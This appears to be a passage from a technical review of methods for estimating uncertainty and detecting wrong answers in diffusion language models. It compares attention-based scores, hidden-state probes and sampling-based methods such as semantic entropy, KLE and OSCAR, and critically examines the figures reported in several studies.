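The setting α is 0.5 by default for models trained to follow instructions. Suppose a left-to-right model writes "The Sydney Opera House" with probabilities of 0.95 for "The", 0.45 for "Sydney" and 0.90 for "Opera", and each token gives its predecessor a weight of 0.6. The confidence is then 0.51 for "Sydney" and 0.60 for "Opera". If "Sydney" had a probability of 0.95, the confidence for "Opera" would be 0.68, so some of the uncertainty about "Sydney" carries over to "Opera".

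RAUQ carries confidence from left to right, which only makes sense if the preceding token influenced the choice of the next one. When the masked model commits "City", "York" and "New" in that order, doubt about "City" should lower the confidence in "York", but RAUQ carries confidence in the opposite direction, from "New" to "York" to "City". If the sampler commits two neighbouring tokens in the same step, neither could influence the choice of the other, but the attention weight between them at the final step may still be large because both are visible by then.

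DiffusionGemma does not commit tokens in a fixed order. On all four diffusion models, RAUQ also has the weaknesses of the final-step probabilities it uses for p.

### How the fixed formulas perform

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested the log-determinant score and RAUQ without any training. The table gives their mean PRRs over the eight datasets, with final-step perplexity for comparison:

| Model | Log-determinant | RAUQ | Perplexity |
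|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-1.5 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Dream | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| ReFusion | 0.08 | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| DiffusionGemma | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

RAUQ is close to perplexity with an attention term added, because both average logarithms over the answer. The attention term makes little difference, changing the mean PRR by between −0.04 and +0.06. It cannot help on multiple-choice questions, since a one-token answer has no preceding token. Without MMLU, RAUQ's mean PRR falls to 0.10 on LLaDA-1.5, 0.09 on Dream and 0.16 on DiffusionGemma, and stays at −0.01 on ReFusion.

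The log-determinant score's one strong result is a PRR of 0.58 on DiffusionGemma's mathematics answers. Without that dataset, its mean PRR for DiffusionGemma would be 0.13 instead of 0.19. On the same questions, its PRR for the other three models is 0.18 to 0.21. Answer length may explain the high result. If Vazhentsev and colleagues used LM-Polygraph's code for this score as well as its datasets, longer solutions would get higher uncertainty regardless of their attention patterns. Dividing the score by the number of tokens, as the original method does, would test this explanation.

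On news summaries, the score reaches 0.29 on LLaDA-1.5, tying the best result of any method there, and 0.23 on DiffusionGemma. Article length may explain part of this, since the default sum includes the prompt, but it cannot explain all of it, because the score is −0.01 on Dream and −0.10 on ReFusion for the same articles.

ReFusion's results also show that the log-determinant score has problems besides an invalid determinant. ReFusion uses causal attention, so its attention matrix is triangular once the tokens are in the order the network processes them. Rearranging the rows and columns in the same way changes neither the determinant nor the set of diagonal entries, so the log-determinant is valid on ReFusion. Its mean PRR is still only 0.08. Self-attention may be a weak signal on these tasks, or the middle layer may be a poor place to measure it.

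### What a trained classifier finds in the weights

Vazhentsev and colleagues also trained Lookback Lens on labelled answers from each dataset. They conclude that detectors built on engineered features, with Lookback Lens as one example, can perform poorly because their assumptions do not suit diffusion. Their own figures give this little support:

| Model | Lookback Lens | Lookback Lens, without MMLU | Commitment probability, without MMLU |
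|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-1.5 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Dream | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| ReFusion | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| DiffusionGemma | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.26 |

On ReFusion, 0.47 is the highest mean of any method in the study, including methods that sample several answers. The poor results behind the researchers' remark come mainly from LLaDA-1.5 and two datasets. Lookback Lens fails on dialogue summaries, with a PRR of −0.09 on LLaDA-1.5 and −0.07 on DiffusionGemma. On MMLU, it scores 0.02 and 0.07 on the same two models.

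The lookback ratio probably fails on MMLU because the answers are one token long, not because of diffusion. When a model produces its first token, there is no new text to attend to. *LEMON* sets the average weight on new text to zero in this case, which makes the lookback ratio 1 for every head and every question, so a classifier cannot learn anything from it. A left-to-right model with one-token answers would have the same problem. Dream and ReFusion score 0.60 and 0.49 on MMLU, but their answers there may have contained more than one token.

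TraceDet and DynHD average about 0.32 over the four models, against 0.40 for Lookback Lens. All three trained on the same number of labelled answers, so labels alone do not explain the good results. TAD, which learns from each token's attention to earlier tokens and from their probabilities, has means of 0.37 to 0.43. Attention therefore seems to offer at least as much information as the record of entropies that TraceDet and DynHD rely on.

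It is less clear that the classifier learns what Chuang and colleagues intended. TriviaQA prompts contain no source text to look back at, yet Lookback Lens has PRRs of 0.51 to 0.67 there. On CoQA, where the prompt includes a text containing the answers, it reaches only 0.19 to 0.34. With so many attention heads as inputs, the classifier may pick up other patterns, such as the length of the answer or the type of question. The training and test questions came from the same dataset, so these figures are an upper limit for new kinds of question.

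### Learning from attention at several steps

Lookback Lens reduces each token's attention to one ratio per head. TDGNet, the detector that Hemmat and colleagues built, keeps track of which token attends to which, and follows these links through the denoising run. It works in four stages:

1. At four points in the run, a program averages the attention weights over all heads in the last layer. It draws a link from token j to token i if i gives j more than a threshold weight.
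2. Each token starts with a summary of its hidden state, the vector that the diffusion model computes for it. Along each link, a small network combines the summaries of both tokens and the attention weight into a message. Each token then averages the messages it receives.
3. A memory for each token takes in these averages one point after another, so it can register that a token's links have changed.
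4. A last network weights the four points by how informative they are, averages over the tokens and outputs the probability that the answer is false.

This design does not depend on left-to-right order. Links can run in either direction, and the training data determine what they mean. The detector adds about 0.16 seconds per answer.

To find out how much the several steps contribute, Hemmat and colleagues also trained a detector on the graph from a single step. They rebuilt an existing method for left-to-right models, CHARM, because its code was not public. On LLaDA, the single-step versions had mean AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.66, depending on the step, and TDGNet reached 0.68. The table compares it with the best single step, halfway through the run, and with a version of TDGNet that has no links:

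| Dataset | Graph from the middle step | TDGNet | TDGNet without links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| TriviaQA | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.43 |

TDGNet scores 0.01 to 0.03 higher than the middle step alone on all four datasets. With 300 test questions per dataset, this is weak evidence that using several steps is better than using one well-chosen step. In a separate test with outputs of 64 tokens, a single graph from the middle step and the last layer reached 0.69. The choice of layer mattered more, since graphs from the first layer scored between 0.50 and 0.58. The log-determinant code and RAUQ use middle layers, which may be another reason for their weak results.

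Hemmat and colleagues' equations suggest that performance collapses without links because the hidden states are lost too. Hidden states reach a token's memory only through messages, and without links there are no messages. The version without links therefore has no information about the answer and should perform at chance. Hemmat and colleagues take the collapse as proof that the structure of attention is essential, but a fairer test would keep the same number of links and connect tokens at random.

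The evidence from single tokens is more direct. Hemmat and colleagues tested a fixed formula, the share of a token's attention that goes to the prompt, to find false tokens. Its AUROC was 0.52 on Natural Questions and 0.42 on TriviaQA. Counting how many other tokens attend strongly to a token gave 0.43 and 0.46. A trained detector that used the graph from a single step reached 0.84 and 0.83, and TDGNet reached 0.87 and 0.85. Both trained detectors also used hidden states, so here too the better results cannot be attributed to attention alone.

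TDGNet does not transfer well between datasets, losing more than half of its advantage over chance. When it was trained on one dataset and tested on another, its AUROCs on LLaDA ranged from 0.49 to 0.62, with a mean of 0.57.

These results suggest that attention in diffusion models contains information about errors, but that its meaning differs between heads, layers and tasks. Lookback Lens is the best evidence because it uses only attention weights. A fixed formula relies on one meaning chosen in advance, and in the existing formulas that meaning depends on left-to-right order.

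The order could be corrected without training. A program could save each token's attention weights at the step when the token is committed, set the weights on other still-masked positions to zero, and rescale the rest to sum to 1. With the prompt left out and the answer tokens sorted by commitment, the matrix would be triangular again, even if the sampler had committed several tokens at once. "Already generated" would then have a clear meaning, and RAUQ could pass uncertainty from earlier commitments to later ones. If the fixed formulas improved on this matrix, the wrong order was the cause of their failure. If they stayed near chance, as the log-determinant does on ReFusion, they were probably measuring the wrong thing.

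## What hidden states and repeated answers reveal

Most single-run scores may perform poorly because the model's computations contain little information about whether an answer is right, or because the scores fail to capture that information. The success of trained attention detectors favours the second explanation. So do the results from hidden states and repeated answers, which both usually rank answers better than final-step probabilities do. But using hidden states requires labelled answers from the same task, and generating repeated answers gives up much of the speed that makes diffusion models attractive.

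### Probing hidden states

In LLaDA, a token's hidden state in each layer is a vector of 4,096 numbers. The network computes its token probabilities from the last layer's hidden states, so a probability score uses only the information that those probabilities retain. A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled answers to predict from hidden states whether an answer is right.

SAPLMA, a probe designed for left-to-right models, uses the hidden state of the answer's last token in a single layer. In a left-to-right model, only that token can attend to the whole answer. In LLaDA and Dream any token can, so the probe depends less on generation order than the attention formulas do. Vazhentsev and colleagues report these mean PRRs:

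| Model | Final-step sequence probability | Commitment probability | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-1.5 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Dream | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| ReFusion | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| DiffusionGemma | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.39 |

SAPLMA beats commitment probability on every model, but only by 0.03 to 0.09, and it was trained on up to 1,000 labelled answers from each dataset. It does best on translation, with PRRs from 0.52 to 0.77, and fails on CoQA, where it never exceeds 0.04. Bad labels probably aren't the cause, because Lookback Lens was trained on the same labels and reached 0.19 to 0.34 on CoQA.

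### Confidence when the question contains typing errors

In August 2026, Yadav and colleagues published a study of the gap between hidden states and confidence, in which they added typing errors to questions and measured how accuracy, confidence and hidden states changed. In the main experiment, they used a program to swap characters in GSM8K problems. They calculated LLaDA's confidence as the geometric mean of its commitment probabilities. They fitted each method on 200 labelled questions and tested it on 400 others.

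The errors reduced LLaDA's accuracy from 56.0 to 37.3 per cent, but its mean confidence fell only from 0.988 to 0.982. The AUROC of that confidence dropped from 0.666 to 0.575. But a probe could tell corrupted questions from clean ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.986.

The typing-error probe was poor at detecting wrong answers. When the researchers used it as an uncertainty score, its AUROC was only 0.533. They argue that it had to fail because it scores the question and so cannot reorder the possible answers. That holds for several answers to one question, but their AUROC compares answers to different questions. A likelier reason is that every test question was corrupted, and the degree of corruption was a poor guide to which ones LLaDA would get wrong.

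They therefore trained a second probe to predict correctness. It averages the hidden states h_i of the answer's L tokens in one layer and applies logistic regression:

$$r = \sigma\left(u^\top \bar{h} + b\right), \qquad \bar{h} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} h_i$$

The vector u and the number b come from the labelled examples, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. The diffusion model itself stays unchanged. These are the results on corrupted questions:

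| Score | Further answers needed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Mean commitment probability | 0 | 0.575 |
| Correctness probe | 0 | 0.665 |
| Agreement with further answers | 1 | 0.711 |
| Correctness probe and agreement combined | 1 | 0.754 |
| Agreement with further answers | 2 | 0.771 |
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.791 |
| Agreement with further answers | 10 | 0.842 |

Simpler signals fitted to labelled data, including token entropy, the lowest commitment probability and answer length, all scored below 0.59, so labels alone do not explain the probe's advantage.

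Part of the probe's advantage comes from detecting hard questions. When the researchers trained it on clean and corrupted examples together, its AUROC rose to 0.720. A probe given only the question reached 0.647. The question alone therefore accounted for about half of the improvement over confidence, and the rest required the answer.

Sampling more answers from the same model adds no outside facts, but it shows how the model spreads its probability over possible answers, which one run does not. The sampling and probe results therefore both suggest that the model contains information about its errors that the confidence score does not capture. Yadav and colleagues instead say that sampling creates new information, while their probe reveals information the model already had.

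### Is the gap specific to diffusion?

The study also includes two left-to-right models, with confidence computed from their ordinary token probabilities. The AUROCs on GSM8K were:

| Model | Kind | Clean questions | Corrupted questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | diffusion | 0.666 | 0.575 |
| Dream | diffusion | 0.565 | 0.540 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | left-to-right | 0.741 | 0.628 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | left-to-right | 0.624 | 0.612 |

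The researchers' figures don't support their conclusion that typing errors harm the ranking more in diffusion models. The left-to-right model LLaMA-3 loses 0.113, more than the 0.091 lost by the diffusion model LLaDA, and the average gap between the two kinds of model is about 0.07 on clean questions and 0.06 on corrupted ones. The left-to-right models do rank better on corrupted questions, but only LLaMA-3's lead over Dream is statistically significant.

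The most useful comparison is between Dream and Qwen2.5-7B, the model it started from. Dream's AUROC is lower by 0.06 on clean questions and 0.07 on corrupted ones, so diffusion lowered AUROC modestly at most in this comparison, which used commitment probabilities on one dataset. The correctness probe also raised LLaMA-3's AUROC on corrupted questions from 0.628 to 0.721, about the same gain as on LLaDA, so diffusion models are not unique in having hidden states with information about correctness that probability scores miss.

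### What the probe cannot do

To test whether the probe's direction u also influences what LLaDA generates, Yadav and colleagues shifted the answer's hidden states along u and measured the change in the answer's log-probability. A shift towards "correct" lowered the log-probability of LLaDA's own answer by 0.0016 per unit, or less than 0.01 at the largest shift of four units. The probability of the correct answer did not measurably change, and neither did accuracy when LLaDA generated the answers again, so the direction helps to flag errors but not to correct them.

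The probe's benefit also depends on the task. It improved the ranking on only five of eleven tasks, and on WinoGrande, a test of pronoun resolution, it lowered the AUROC by 0.070. A probe trained on GSM8K kept most of its advantage when the typing errors were of a different kind, but it added only 0.021 to the AUROC on the science questions of ARC-Challenge. Retraining it on labelled ARC questions added 0.105. Even on GSM8K, the gain varied with the random choice of typing errors, and the probe did worse than confidence in one of four repetitions.

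According to the paper's limitations section, the swaps left numbers intact, but in an earlier analysis only 46 per cent of the questions kept all their numbers. When a swap changed a number, LLaDA could solve the altered problem correctly and still be marked wrong. On the questions that kept all their numbers, confidence had an AUROC of 0.550 and the probe 0.732, so faulty labels do not explain the gap. A test with real human misspellings gave a similar result (0.633 for confidence and 0.781 for the probe). But LLaDA's accuracy in that test was 76.5 per cent, well above the 56.0 per cent for clean questions, so some other setting must have differed.

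### How to score agreement

The agreement score in that study is the share of further answers that match the first. Matches are easy to check when the answers are numbers, but for free text, a second model has to classify whether two answers have the same meaning.

Semantic entropy sorts the sampled answers into groups with the same meaning, adds up the sequence probabilities in each group, and rescales the sums to total 1. If P_c is the result for group c, the score is

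$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_{c} P_c \ln P_c$$

Kernel language entropy (KLE) uses only the texts. A program rates the similarity of every pair of answers, arranges the ratings in a matrix K and scales the matrix so that its diagonal sums to 1. The score depends on the matrix's eigenvalues λ_j:

$$\mathrm{KLE} = -\mathrm{Tr}(K \ln K) = -\sum_{j} \lambda_j \ln \lambda_j$$

If any two answers either mean the same thing or have nothing in common, the eigenvalues are the shares of answers in each meaning group, and KLE is the entropy of those shares. KLE counts partly similar answers as partly agreeing.

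Suppose a model answers two questions five times each. Asked for the capital of Australia, it gives "Canberra" four times and "Sydney" once. Asked for the capital of the United States from 1785 to 1790, it gives "Philadelphia" twice, "New York" twice and "Boston" once. The sequence probabilities are invented but have the faults described earlier, so some wrong answers get 0.9 while right ones get 0.1 or less:

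| Question | Count | Entropy of the count | Summed probabilities | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Canberra 4, Sydney 1 | 0.50 | Canberra 4 × 0.1 = 0.4, Sydney 0.9 | 0.62 |
| United States | Philadelphia 2, New York 2, Boston 1 | 1.05 | Philadelphia 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, New York 2 × 0.05 = 0.1, Boston 0.1 | 0.39 |

The plain count correctly ranks the second question as more uncertain. Applying the weights reverses that ranking and also makes "Sydney" the top answer to the first question, although four of the five answers were "Canberra".

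Vazhentsev and colleagues find that semantic entropy is much weaker than KLE on three of the four models. The table gives the mean PRRs over eight datasets and the results on MMLU alone:

| Model | Semantic entropy, mean | KLE, mean | Sequence probability, MMLU | Semantic entropy, MMLU | KLE, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-1.5 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Dream | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
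| ReFusion | 0.12 | 0.39 | −0.09 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| DiffusionGemma | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.21 |

The MMLU columns suggest that how semantic entropy compares with KLE depends on the quality of its weights. Semantic entropy beats KLE on Dream and DiffusionGemma, where sequence probability ranks answers well. On ReFusion, where sequence probability is no better than chance, the weights ruin a useful signal. The two methods tie on DiffusionGemma only when MMLU is included; without it, KLE leads by 0.31 to 0.26. They also treat partial similarity differently, so the weights may not explain the whole gap.

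Comparing whole texts can also work poorly. On GSM8K, KLE has a PRR of only 0.17 on LLaDA-1.5 and 0.18 on DiffusionGemma, although it reaches 0.60 on Dream. Two correct solutions can be worded quite differently, and an incorrect solution may differ from a correct one in only a single number. Yadav and colleagues got much better results on GSM8K by matching answers directly. EigenScore, which measures how widely the vector representations of the sampled answers are spread, also does better than KLE on LLaDA-1.5 (0.45) and DiffusionGemma (0.72).

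### OSCAR and entropy across runs

Most sampling methods get different answers by drawing tokens at random. *OSCAR*, published in April 2026, instead changes the order in which a masked model fills its positions. It runs eight generations in parallel, each with its own random order, and compares the final tokens at each position. If p̂_i(v) is the share of runs that end with token v at position i, the cross-run entropy is

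$$H_i = -\sum_{v} \hat{p}_i(v) \ln \hat{p}_i(v)$$

Suppose five of eight runs answer "The Sydney Opera House" and three answer "The Australian War Memorial". The cross-run entropy at the second position is 0.66. Within each run, the network's entropy at that position may be close to zero by the final step, because the surrounding words all support "Sydney" or "Australian". Cross-run entropy measures whether committing tokens in a different order would have led to a different answer. Entropy within a run doesn't capture this because it measures doubt given the tokens that run has already committed.

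Runs can also agree when the network's own distribution shows considerable uncertainty. If the network gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.55 in every order and the sampler always takes the most probable token, all eight runs give the same answer and the cross-run entropy is zero. Comparing tokens by position also counts a harmless shift as disagreement. For example, "Sydney Opera House" and "The Sydney Opera House" differ at every position they share.

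*OSCAR* reports that its signal surpasses trained detectors. The mean AUROCs on LLaDA show that this depends on what is being scored:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| TraceDet, as reported elsewhere | 72.0% |
| OSCAR after correction, graded by exact match | 76.4% |
| OSCAR, cross-run entropy alone | 82.7% |
| DynHD, as reported elsewhere | 84.2% |
| OSCAR after correction, graded by GPT-4o | 86.5% |

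Cross-run entropy alone beats TraceDet but not DynHD. OSCAR beats DynHD only after it re-masks the doubtful passages, regenerates them using text retrieved from Wikipedia, and has GPT-4o grade the new answers. Because that comparison tests different answers, it doesn't show that OSCAR's uncertainty score is better for the original ones.

The baseline figures are no more reliable. Those for TraceDet and the older methods match the figures reported by Qian and colleagues, who used 300 test questions per dataset and labels from GPT-4o mini, whereas OSCAR used 500 questions and GPT-4o. A note in the preprint says the trained detectors were graded by exact match, but DynHD was not. The preprint also says its confidence intervals on TriviaQA and HotpotQA exclude DynHD's 84.2 per cent, but the HotpotQA interval, 83.2 to 89.9, includes it.

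The preprint reports an AUROC of 83 per cent on CommonsenseQA, which is hard to explain because it also reports that the runs agree almost completely there and that cross-run entropy is about zero. About 15 per cent of the answers were wrong, and a score that is nearly the same for every answer gives little basis for separating them from the correct ones. Beating TraceDet also doesn't show that eight runs are needed, since *TRE* reports results comparable to or better than TraceDet's without any additional generation. The case for cross-run entropy therefore still rests more on the idea than on the measurements.

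### What repetition costs

Vazhentsev and colleagues found that, on LLaDA-1.5, KLE needs 95 to 1,870 trillion extra arithmetic operations (TFLOPs) per question, while the local version of D-CoCoA needs 0.2 to 3.9 trillion. Almost all of KLE's extra operations come from generating the further answers.

A few additional answers may be enough. The hybrid that adds sampled answers to the local version of D-CoCoA had a mean PRR of 0.37 with one sampled answer and 0.38 with two, and ten brought no further improvement. In the typing-error study, ten answers helped more than two, but the first one brought about half of the total gain over confidence.

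OSCAR's eight generations plus correction take only 1.3 times as long as one generation, because the hardware processes the generations as a batch. Peak memory rises from 19.2 to 32.1 gigabytes. Eight generations still need roughly eight times the arithmetic, so the low delay depends on spare capacity. On a busy server, they would take the place of other users' requests.

### When every answer repeats the same error

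Comparing repeated answers cannot reveal an error that the model makes every time. *OSCAR* found that all eight LLaDA runs agreed on something false in 38 of 245 cases on TriviaQA (15.5 per cent) and 63 of 315 on HotpotQA (20 per cent). The preprint calls these cases token positions, but the totals of 245 and 315 equal the number of wrong answers among its 500 questions for each dataset. In the remaining cases, the runs disagreed at least somewhat, though not always enough to distinguish the errors from right answers.

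Yadav and colleagues suggest that LLaDA turns a question with typing errors into a coherent but different one and then solves that confidently. If it made the same substitution every time, repeated answers would agree on the wrong result. But their AUROC of 0.842 for ten further answers implies that most wrong answers were less consistent than that.

Drawing more samples does not help when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer. If it answers "Philadelphia" in every run, the plain count and KLE both give an uncertainty of zero, and so does semantic entropy, whatever the weights. A hidden-state probe might still flag the answer, but none of these studies tested probes separately on such cases. Otherwise, the check has to come from outside the model, such as from a retrieved document that names New York.
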